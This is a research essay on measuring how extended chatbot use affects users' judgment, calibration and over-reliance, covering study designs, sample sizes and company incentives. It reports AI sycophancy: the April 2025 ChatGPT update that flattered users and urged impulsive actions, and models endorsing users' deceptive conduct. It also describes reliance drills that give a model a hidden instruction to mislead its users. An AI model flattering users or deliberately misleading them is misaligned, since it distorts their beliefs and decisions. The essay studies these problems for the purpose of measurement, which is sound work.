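*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They tried to separate the effects of an assistant from the reasons people use it, which can't be done with logs alone. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned each of them one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence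 on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version of the paper reported that the voice modes seemed to have some benefits over text, but that those benefits faded among heavy users. The updated version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of condition, and people who trusted it more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

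The researchers assigned the mode and topic at random, but participants decided how long to chat. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more. A company that had only the logs and questionnaires could easily have concluded that heavy use does harm. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one for four weeks is better or worse than not using one.

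The trial shows that a company can keep nearly a thousand people in a randomized study for a month. But the trial included no questions with right answers, so it measured neither over-reliance nor calibration. Most of Google DeepMind's five-day study also lacked such questions, and it tested over-reliance only once, at the end.

Independent researchers in England plan to test Google's and Microsoft's products. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes randomized trials due in spring and summer 2027. One will test the guided mode of Google's Gemini for maths homework over six weeks. Another will compare revision using guided and standard versions of Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot to revision without AI, then test students unaided one to two weeks later.

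The third trial, in up to 20 schools, will test how well 13- and 14-year-olds judge when to hand a task to AI and, about three weeks later, how much they remember. To judge this well, pupils need to know how well they would do alone and how much the assistant would help. If the researchers also ask pupils to predict both, they could find out whether poor decisions come from mistaken beliefs or from a wish to finish sooner.

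### What usage logs can and can't show

An AI product's logs may record when someone copies a reply, edits a draft, opens a cited source or comes back to point out a mistake. Each of these actions can reflect either good or bad judgment, as the bookkeeper's case shows.

| What the log records | If her judgment is good | If her judgment is poor |
|---|---|---|
| She copies an answer unchanged | She knew enough to see that it was right | She didn't check it |
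| She edits a draft | She fixed a mistake | She polished the wording and left the mistake in, or added one |
| She opens a cited source | She compared it with the answer | She glanced at it and felt reassured |
| She returns to correct an error | She notices errors | She noticed this one because it caused trouble, and missed others |
| She asks nothing further | The answer was good and she could tell | She was satisfied with a wrong answer |

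Following the same person for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant makes 20 errors per 100 answers and the bookkeeper corrects 4 of them. After an update, it makes 5 errors per 100 and she corrects 2. Her corrections have halved, which looks like complacency, but she now catches 40 percent of the errors, up from 20 percent. The log records only her corrections, so the company can't calculate either percentage without knowing how many answers were wrong.

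For some tasks, the company could check afterwards whether the assistant's answers were correct. It could pay accountants to mark a sample of tax answers, or run the code that the assistant wrote. It would then know which copied answers were wrong and could estimate how well users tell right output from wrong, provided that copying an answer usually means accepting it. Questions about relationships or careers may have no right answer.

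Users' beliefs are harder to recover from logs. A bookkeeper who copies an answer may be certain of it, or may think it has a 60 percent chance of being right and plan to ask a colleague. The log looks the same in both cases. Users sometimes express doubt, for example by writing "are you sure?", but those who do are probably not typical of everyone who feels it.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that even a long chat history omits how the user interpreted the replies, what advice she got elsewhere and what else happened in her life. The bookkeeper may not learn the consequences of the assistant's answer until a letter comes from the tax office eight months later. If she deals with it by phoning the client and a colleague, the AI company's record still ends with her thanking the assistant.

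## How could a company measure the effect of its own assistant?

The company's record of the bookkeeper ends when she thanks the assistant. To find out how good her judgment is, and whether it is changing, the company has to test her. Fan looked for research linking people's everyday use of a general-purpose assistant to later tests of what they could do without it, and found none at any meaningful scale. Controlled trials also tend to be short. Those that *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly concerned companionship and emotional dependence.

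A company could use existing methods to run a longer study. It would follow the same people for a year, test them at intervals on questions with known answers, and randomly vary something about the assistant they use between tests.

### A panel of new users

The company should begin with one kind of work that has checkable answers, such as tax questions from small businesses. It should recruit users in their first week with the product, because by six months their habits may already have formed. Most will have used another assistant before, so the company should ask about that experience.

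Participants need to know that the company will link their chats to their test results, and that some answers in the test sessions will be wrong. Fan proposes several safeguards for a similar study of students, and most of them apply here too. People can leave without penalty, the researchers delete the data after a fixed time, and nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals. The bookkeeper's employer, for example, never sees her score.

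The first session takes about an hour and covers all four things she can be right or wrong about:

1. She predicts how many of 15 tax questions she will get right alone, and how many she would get right with the assistant. Then she answers them alone.
2. For each of three kinds of question, she estimates how many of the assistant's answers out of 100 would be right. The company gets the true figure by running the assistant on several hundred such questions.
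3. She sees 30 new questions, each with a recorded answer from the assistant. Ten of these answers are wrong. She can check them however she likes, and she then accepts, corrects or rejects each one and gives the probability that her final answer is right.

The questions a user answers alone should match the ones she answers with the assistant's help. Fan learned this from a failed pilot with data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could infer little about the effect of AI from the gap in scores.

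A third of the recorded answers are wrong, far more than she would meet in ordinary use, and this distorts any measure of her calibration. Suppose she ends up right on 97 percent of the questions where the assistant was right and 40 percent of those where it was wrong, which gives her 78 percent on the test. At the same rates, she would be right 94 percent of the time with an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time. If her average confidence is 94 percent, she looks 16 points overconfident in the test but is well calibrated in ordinary use. The company should therefore weight her results to match the assistant's real error rate. The same correction would shrink the overconfidence that many experiments with planted errors report.

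She repeats the session after one, three, six and twelve months. The company needs five versions of the test, given in different orders to different people, so that an easy version in month six doesn't look like progress. The versions can't be very short. Peh and colleagues point out that how well someone does on one task is a weak guide to how well she does on the next, so a score from a few questions depends heavily on which ones she got.

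The main set of recorded answers should come from the same version of the assistant all year, so that if a user gets better at spotting the wrong ones, it is the user who has changed. Peh and colleagues recommend remeasuring the difficulty of test questions whenever the model changes. A shorter extra set of answers from the current version would show whether its mistakes are harder to spot.

Some answers can't be judged until months later. In each session, the bookkeeper could pick three real answers that she acted on that week and estimate the probability that each will prove correct. Two months later, the company would ask her what happened and pay an accountant to check. A letter from the tax office might take eight months to arrive, so the last follow-up should also cover the earliest answers.

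Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know someone is recording their chats, and that volunteers may be unusual to begin with. Repeated tests might also make the bookkeeper more suspicious than she would otherwise become. To check this, the company could randomly choose some recruits to take their first test at six months and compare them with others who have already taken three tests by then. Nobody should see the correct answers until the study ends, because Jones and colleagues found that such feedback changes how much people rely on an assistant.

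### Why comparing old users with new ones misleads

Comparing long-time users of the assistant with new ones would be much quicker. Anthropic (2026) did this in its March *Anthropic Economic Index report*, using conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

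Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but it cautions that early adopters may differ from later ones in lasting ways and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. It also notes that Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded and may have missed its own mistakes.

As with auto-approval in Claude Code, users leaving could be enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of 100 new users succeed in 80 percent of conversations and half in 60 percent. If 40 of the stronger users and 20 of the weaker ones remain after six months, the average rises from 70 to 73.3 percent.

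Following the same people solves this problem, but it makes the effect of experience with the assistant hard to separate from other changes over the same period. The bookkeeper is new in January and has six months' experience by June, but by then the company has also released a new model and tax season has ended. Her tenure always equals the current date minus her sign-up date, so no statistical adjustment can vary one of these three quantities while holding the other two fixed.

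| Comparison | What it holds constant | What could be mistaken for an effect of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| New and old users in the same month | Model version and season | Differences in who signed up early and who stayed |
| The same people in January and June | The people | A new model, the season, practice with the test |
| People who joined in January and people who joined in June, each tested in their first week | Tenure | Nothing, since tenure is the same |

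The last comparison is useful because it shows how much scores differ for reasons other than how long people have used the assistant. If the January recruits improve by six points between January and June, but the June recruits start four points higher than the January recruits did, most of the improvement probably has little to do with months of use. The company should therefore recruit a fresh group every few months. The comparison still isn't conclusive, because people who join in June may differ from people who join in January.

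### What random assignment can separate

Random assignment gives more reliable answers, although to narrower questions. Many technology companies already keep a holdout group. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments and keep some users out of all of them, which lets the platforms measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

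Suppose the company wants to test the effect of having the assistant say how sure it is of each answer. It gives this feature to a random half of the panel for six months. If these people accept fewer wrong answers than the other half at the end of that period, the feature may be helping them in the moment without changing their habits, or they may have become better judges who would do well even without it.

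Google had the same difficulty when it studied how people learn to ignore ads. It solved this by showing two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned earlier. These studies contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

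The panel's test sessions serve the same purpose, because everyone judges the same recorded answers whichever version of the assistant they use at work. The test has right answers, so it can show whether habits have improved as well as whether they have changed. Google's researchers measured clicks on ads, which could show only that habits had changed.

To see habits change before the experiment ended, Hohnhold and colleagues also picked a new random set of users each day to get the new version for that day only, and compared them with people who had been getting it for weeks. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a simpler method, used at Microsoft, which looks for a trend in the effect while the experiment is running. But this method can mistake a seasonal effect for learning. If warnings about uncertain answers matter most in the weeks before a tax deadline, their effect will seem to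 grow and then fade, even if no bookkeeper has learned anything.

A staggered release can separate the effects of a new model from those of the season. The company gives the model to a random half of the panel in March and to everyone else in June. Between those dates, the two halves differ only in the model they use, with the same average tenure and the same tax season.

The company can also vary how much people use the assistant by offering a random half of the panel a free upgrade or a weekly reminder. If 60 percent of that half become regular users, compared with 40 percent of the other half, the offer has changed the behaviour of about one person in five. A one-point difference between the two halves' average scores would then suggest an effect of about five points on the people who were persuaded. This assumes that the offer affects judgment only by increasing use, so a reminder that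 also advised people to check important answers would invalidate the estimate.

All these comparisons must include people who stop using the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) notes that averages over active users can mislead when an experiment changes who stays active. If warnings annoy careless users into leaving, the remaining users will look more careful. The company should pay people to take the later tests whether or not they still use the assistant.

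Randomization does not help when people refuse the assignment. METR found that programmers wouldn't give up AI even for single tasks, so a company would struggle to find users willing to go without it for a year. Anyone who agreed could secretly use a competitor's assistant. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each person to work always with AI or always without it, but expects even more people would decline to take part.

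The unaided part of the test follows the first three of these ideas, since it is brief and paid, and everyone gets comparable questions. Most people are willing to work without an assistant for 20 minutes. The result shows what the bookkeeper can do alone after a year of using AI, but not what she could have done after a year without it. The company can therefore measure the effect of a feature, a model or somewhat heavier use, but it probably can't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI.

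### Testing before, during and after

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used a small version of this design, and it shows why the company needs to test people without help both before and after they use the assistant. In a session of about an hour, 124 American graduates solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle had six objects to put in order using five rules. People worked alone for about 8 minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, and then alone again.

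The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. People earned one point for each solved puzzle, and points earned money. One group paid 0.1 of a point per request, another paid 0.18, and a third had no AI. The researchers varied the price because they couldn't order people to ask for more or less help. A company might use a free upgrade in the same way. The table shows how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

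| Group | Average requests for help | Improvement from first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that easier access to help leads to less learning, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that the difference between the cheap AI and no AI passes a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. A conventional two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the group that previously had cheap AI was slower.

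Performance with help was a misleading guide to later performance without it. When the researchers used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last phase, they overestimated it by 0.22 objects a minute for those who had asked for AI help and underestimated it by 0.15 for the others.

The first phase matters just as much because people who started out weaker improved more. Without a starting score, the researchers could have confused room for improvement with an effect of AI. People who spent more of the middle phase thinking before they asked for help also tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no detectable difference. But people chose how long to think, and more determined people may both think longer and learn faster. Also, 33 of the 82 people who could have asked for help never did.

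The study measured skill but included no bad advice, so it did not test whether people could recognise it. A year-long study needs to measure both. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people use a system. Even longer studies tend to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well on their own.

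### Where the wrong answers come from

To measure whether the bookkeeper accepts wrong answers, the company needs to know which answers were wrong. It can look for natural errors in her real work, give her a fixed test, or plant errors in what the assistant tells her.

| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, found later | Real mistakes in real work, with real consequences | Someone has to check a very large number of answers |
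| Fixed test questions | The same errors for everyone, at no risk to clients | People know they are taking a test |
| Planted errors in ordinary work | People behave as they normally do | The company deceives its users and may harm them |

To find natural errors, the company has to check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody complained about, because users report only the errors they notice.

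Fixed questions are easier to work with, but they become less useful over time. People may talk about them, and a wrong answer that seemed convincing in 2025 may look clumsy next to a newer model's mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the output around them is more convincing. An experimenter who invents errors could easily make them too obvious.

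*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes one way to write believable errors. The researchers wrote errors that an AI might make by misreading the task, overgeneralising or reasoning incompletely, and avoided trivial slips. They acknowledge that the types of error differed between tasks, which may have affected how people responded. This would be a serious flaw in a study over time, because a switch from wrong figures to missing steps could look like a decline in users' judgment.

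A better method is to collect the assistant's own mistakes. The company asks it thousands of questions with known answers and puts its wrong answers in the test. These errors are as subtle as the ones it makes in normal use, and the company doesn't have to wait for the bookkeeper to run into them.

Frequent errors, whatever their source, change the behaviour that the company is trying to measure. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI that made errors on 10, 30 or 50 percent of tasks. People who saw more errors used it less. A company that planted many errors would therefore make its users warier, and might then report that they had become more careful on their own.

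People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked students to pick out cancerous cells in images. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed about half of the cancerous ones. The researchers then ran an experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Some images were test items with known answers, and people saw the correct answer after each one. Cancerous cells appeared in either a fifth or half of the test items, but always in a fifth of the other images. When the share in the test items was half, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images too.

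If the same is true of an assistant's errors, a test in which a third of the answers are wrong will make the bookkeeper look more alert than she is at work. This should distort comparisons between months less than the absolute figures, as long as the share of wrong answers stays the same. The company could check a small sample of her real work to see how far the test results differ from it.

### Reliance drills

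Hunter and colleagues propose a test they call a reliance drill. An organisation deliberately makes a real AI system perform worse during ordinary work, then checks whether people follow its advice on problems they would have solved better alone. People pass if they notice and reject the system's mistakes.

They compare drills to phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Large companies often run phishing tests themselves and smaller ones hire specialists, and Hunter and colleagues expect that drills could work the same way. They set out five steps:

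1. Choose the mistake. It should not be too obvious, but it should be serious enough to make the advice worse than the person's own work. An investigator can edit the output by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. With such an instruction, GPT-4o mini confidently gave the wrong heart condition for a textbook case that it normally got right.
2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill in the middle of real work is the most realistic and the most dangerous.
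3. Run the drill.
4. Look for harm. The investigators correct any damage and watch for less obvious effects, such as anxious staff or people who now distrust good advice.
5. Correct over-reliance, beginning with a simple warning and moving on to training if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change its procedures or even withdraw the AI.

The main example is a hospital where doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. Drills would plant a small but important medical error in about one draft in a thousand. The email system would stop any doctor who tried to send it, tell her about the mistake and flag her as possibly over-reliant. Doctors could suspend the drills when they needed to send something urgent.

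At that rate, drills are too rare to measure one person's habits. A doctor who sends 50 drafts a day would get a drill about once every 20 working days, so ten results would take about 200 working days. If the hospital ran drills more often, the doctors would learn to expect them. It could instead pool the results of many doctors.

A drill also shows only whether a doctor catches errors. A doctor who distrusts every draft and rewrites it would always pass, so the hospital would need to record how she treats good drafts as well, as Peh and colleagues' test does. Hunter and colleagues prefer a narrow definition of over-reliance, under which a doctor who misses an error has over-relied only if she would have avoided it alone. They deal with this by choosing errors that a competent doctor should not make. That is reasonable for doctors, but it would be much harder to do for users of a general-purpose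 assistant.

Hunter and colleagues suggest a test of whether drills work, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice with one or two drills, followed by feedback. If the third group accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but had lower overall scores because of the drills, those students might have become too suspicious of the AI.

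#### Consent, correction and high stakes

The comparison with phishing is weaker for an AI company than for a hospital. A hospital employs the doctors and controls the email system, so it can stop a bad message before a patient sees it. An AI company can't stop the bookkeeper from reading a false deadline in a chat and then phoning a client with it.

An AI company should therefore plant errors only for people who have agreed to it, and only in test sessions or in products where it can block the user's final action. An email tool can hold a message and a programming tool can block a change, but a chat window can't stop someone from believing what she has read. The company should correct each error as soon as the person has decided, and let people pause the planted errors at any time. The correction is feedback and may change later behaviour, but that is acceptable where real work is at stake.

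Live drills are unacceptable in some settings. Hunter and colleagues say, for example, that it is never safe for an AI system to mislead its user in nuclear command, and they would run military drills only in a dedicated training environment. The same reasoning should rule out live drills in medical emergencies, and probably also around legal deadlines and in conversations with people in distress.

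Consent makes drills less realistic, because people who know that some answers may be deliberately wrong will probably check more carefully. Hunter and colleagues also worry that people might avoid drills by switching to an unmonitored AI system, which users of a consumer assistant could do in seconds. For most companies, recorded mistakes in a marked test session are the better choice. They give up some realism, but users don't rely on the wrong answers for real tasks such as filing a tax return.

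### How many errors a study needs

Suppose users accept 60 percent of wrong answers, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 65 percent. Sixty percent is a plausible starting point, close to the 61 percent who followed the always-wrong adviser in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. The company compares two groups and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If every error came from a different person, the number needed would be:

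errors per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 - 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance.

The company needs fewer users if it shows each one ten errors, but ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by different people, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.2, the company has to multiply the number of errors it would need with one per person by 1 + (10 - 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. That brings the requirement to about 4,100 errors per group, or 410 users.

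A company with millions of users could easily test 410 people in each group, but finding 4,100 natural errors per group is much harder. If the assistant is wrong on 5 percent of tasks, experts would have to check about 82,000 tasks per group. At five minutes per task, checking both groups would take them nearly 14,000 hours.

| Share of tasks the assistant gets wrong | Tasks to check per user | Tasks to check per group |
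|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 21,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 82,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 410,000 |

Each improvement in the model makes this worse. At an error rate of 1 percent, a user would need about 1,000 checkable tasks to see ten wrong answers, and many users would not complete that many in a year. Another AI model could screen the answers first, but it would tend to miss the errors that both models make, which are likely to be the ones that fool people too. So to measure over-reliance, a company with a good assistant has to take most of the wrong answers from a prepared set. It can use natural errors to check how realistic the test is. With ten prepared wrong answers in each session, 410 users supply all 4,100 decisions in about an hour each.

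Adjusting for each person's score on the starting test further reduces the number of users needed. If a person's tendency to accept errors is stable, her scores on two such tests should correlate at about 0.7, and the adjustment would roughly halve the number. The company would also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. If half of the participants left, as in the ten-month IWM panel, it would have to recruit 820 people per group to keep 410.

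Experiments that only encourage use need far more people. If the encouragement changes the behaviour of one person in five, a five-point effect on those people becomes a one-point difference between the groups. Detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people, or more than 10,000 per group. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, with samples in the thousands. The five-point rise in this example is about 0.2 standard deviations of users' scores, so 410 people per group is near the minimum for a careful study.

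### What to report, and what would count as worse

A company could report the results in five figures:

1. The accuracy that users expect from the assistant minus its actual accuracy, for each kind of question.
2. The share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that users accept, on the set of recorded answers that stays the same all year.
3. The cost of the mistakes these habits would cause at the assistant's real error rate, first with both kinds of mistake counting equally and then with an accepted error counting ten times as much as a rejected right answer.
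4. Users' average confidence in their final answers minus the share that were right, weighted to match the real error rate.
5. Users' scores without the assistant, and how far their own predictions differed from those scores.

The company should report each figure with its margin of error, the version of the assistant and the number of people who have dropped out. It should also name in advance a few groups to examine separately, such as beginners and experienced bookkeepers. Li and colleagues note that an average can hide harm to a group, but that a badly designed search through groups can produce unreliable findings.

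The company should publish its rules for interpreting the results before it collects any data. Otherwise it could attribute a rise in acceptance to users' growing confidence in a better product, and a fall to their growing discernment. Fan does something similar for skills, listing in advance what would count as evidence of harm and of benefit, and expects a mixture to be the most likely result. For calibration, the rules could be as follows, where "rises" and "falls" mean changes relative to the comparison group that exceed the margin of error.

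| Verdict | Result after twelve months |
|---|---|
| Better | The cost of mistakes falls under both weightings, and overconfidence in final answers does not rise |
| Worse | The cost of mistakes rises under both weightings, or overconfidence rises and the cost falls under neither |
| Unclear | Anything else, or any result if more than 40 percent of either group has dropped out |

The 40 percent limit and the weightings are matters of judgment, but choosing them in advance prevents the company from picking whichever give the best headline. Unaided skill does not affect the verdict, because losing a skill is not in itself poor calibration. The company should still publish that figure, since many users would want to know it.

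Under these rules, the bookkeeper whose threshold fell between month 1 and month 6 would count as unclear, because her new habits made her mistakes less harmful under one weighting and more harmful under the other. To reach a firmer verdict, the company would have to decide before the study which weighting fits its users' work.

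## Do AI companies have reason to run and publish such measurements?

The panel would be fairly cheap. With 820 recruits in each of two groups and five one-hour sessions, a company would pay for at most 8,200 hours of participants' time. At the two rates METR paid its programmers, $50 and $150 an hour, that comes to $410,000 and $1.23 million, plus the cost of staff and marking the answers.

Acting on the results could cost much more. Suppose the study shows that people judge answers better when the assistant says how sure it is, but 1 percent of subscribers find this annoying and cancel. A company with ten million subscribers paying $20 a month would lose $24 million a year. A rival that never ran the study would lose nothing and might gain some of those subscribers.

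The usual measures, ratings and return visits, are also available within days, while the panel takes a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in just under a year. A year-long study of users during that time would have described their habits with a product that changed five times.

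Li and colleagues, comparing chatbots with social media, add an organisational reason. Staff can reproduce a bad answer, compare it with others and assign it to a team. A gradual change in users' confidence leaves no single answer to examine, so it is less likely to get the same attention.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said ChatGPT also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

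User ratings influenced the update twice, first in training and then in testing. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It then tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the model. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up could be expected to do well on that test.

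OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic. It points out that a company may check hundreds of signals before a release, that odd behaviour is common in models under development, and that relying on a tester's hunch feels risky.

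Later reporting suggests that return visits mattered too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that the update beat other candidates partly because people were more likely to come back to it each day. They also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

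OpenAI was already running a trial that gave two groups of users different versions of the model. If it had asked both groups a few questions with known answers, and how sure they were of their answers, it could have seen whether the new version was making people more confident without making them more accurate. This would probably not have detected the encouragement of anger and impulsive decisions, which can't be scored against known answers.

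In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret what the assistant encouraged, but a bookkeeper who never discovers that a depreciation rule was out of date will be as satisfied after a year as on the first day. In its second account, OpenAI went further and promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when trial users like it. These tests examine the model, so they still don't measure what happens to users' judgment.

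### Do people prefer an assistant that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

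People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Anthropic saw a similar preference in its own ratings, where conversations flagged for possible distortion got more approval than average.

The experiments didn't measure calibration directly, because nobody can say for certain who was right in each quarrel. But the flattering replies were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The extra conviction therefore had no basis in the facts of the quarrels. People who say they would use a chatbot again also may not do so, although the return visits that the New York Times described point in the same direction.

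People will accept only so much flattery. Many ChatGPT users complained within days of the April update because its flattery was so obvious. A company that relied on complaints would therefore catch obvious flattery but miss subtle flattery, which is more likely to change what people believe.

### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

How much a company stands to lose from better-calibrated users depends on how it makes money. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising. It began showing ads to some American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain ad-free, so it depends on subscriptions and usage fees.

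| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Likely effect of better-calibrated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals | Lower revenue if users had overestimated the benefit, higher if they had underestimated it |
| Usage fees | More work handed to the assistant | Fewer unsuitable tasks, but more repeated attempts and checks |
| Advertising | More visits and more time | Lower revenue if users come back less often |

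With a flat subscription, a company gains nothing directly when a subscriber sends more messages, and it has to pay for the computing. It needs subscribers to renew, which depends on what they think the assistant is worth. If they overestimate how much time it saves them, as people did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the company has little commercial reason to correct them.

Usage fees only partly discourage companies from running and publishing these measurements. When a customer notices a mistake and asks for another attempt, the company usually gets paid again. It can also charge for having a second model check the first one's work. The customer is often a business that sees the bill every month and can compare it with the results. Still, the company earns more when people hand over tasks they could have done better themselves.

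Advertising gives a company the strongest reason to care about visits for their own sake. When OpenAI announced its ads, it said they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in the product. The October memo reportedly set a target for daily users. That target doesn't strictly conflict with the statement about time spent, because a company can pursue more daily users without trying to lengthen each visit. But an assistant that tells people they could manage without it would make the target harder to reach.

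### What a bad result could cost

Suppose the panel finds that users accept 65 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The company now has a written record of this. If an American user sues over bad advice, her lawyers can demand the company's internal research, and proof that the company knew of a danger and gave no warning can increase the damages. Not measuring this is only a partial defence, since courts often also ask what a company should have known.

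Press coverage could be bad even if every figure was accurate. As with the 80 percent figure from Shaw and Nave's experiment, a headline that a company's users accept two thirds of its assistant's errors could leave out important context, such as how rare the errors were. The company might have halved its error rate that year and still look worse than a competitor that published no figures.

### Commercial reasons to measure

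Business customers are the most likely to want this information because they pay for the errors they accept. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that it had prepared partly with AI and that contained invented references. Both businesses bore the cost of the errors, so the AI developers had a reason to act only if their customers demanded it.

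Many customers don't ask for such measurements. Bellwether (2025), a non-profit that studies education, found that too many decisions about AI in schools depend on popularity, marketing and what other schools use. Businesses may become more demanding as their AI bills grow. Fortune (2026) reported that a study published by OpenAI in August found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee among business customers. Firms differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that AI is useless to them, but it gives finance directors a reason to ask what happens to the work that AI produces.

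Insurers could also create demand for these measurements. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A business that loses this cover might want evidence that its staff catch the assistant's mistakes, and an insurer might offer better terms to a business with such evidence. This is mostly speculation for now, because insurers would first need to know whether good scores on such a test are associated with fewer claims.

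Another argument is that miscalibrated users eventually leave. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, 2024 guidance from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reviews about 50 papers and warns that mistaken expectations can erode trust until people abandon the product. It cites research showing that people form these expectations early and keep them for a long time, but none showing that mistaken expectations lead people to leave.

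That step seems plausible for users who discover that the assistant has let them down. But if users discover only a quarter of its errors, as in the earlier bookkeeper example, most mistaken confidence will never lead to disappointment. The argument is stronger for under-reliance. Someone who wrongly thinks the assistant is bad at tax questions has an obvious reason to cancel, and the company would profit from changing her mind.

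A company has good reason to run the study but little reason to publish all of it. The same test sessions show both under-reliance, where people reject good answers, and over-reliance, where they accept bad ones. Correcting under-reliance increases use, but correcting over-reliance may reduce it, so we should expect companies to be more eager to look for and discuss under-reliance than over-reliance.

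Some AI companies have published unflattering results. Anthropic found that programmers learned less with an AI assistant, and OpenAI found that study mode made no clear difference in neuroscience. These examples show that a company can publish such results and stay in business, and customers may value a reputation for candour. But Anthropic's experiment used GPT-4o, a competitor's model, and outsiders can't know what the companies found but didn't publish.

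### OpenAI's advice to governments

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Responsible AI in Education*, a report on its work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the report advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto, and to keep signs of adoption separate from evidence of learning. This is good advice, and it applies to OpenAI itself, which is the supplier in the programmes the report describes.

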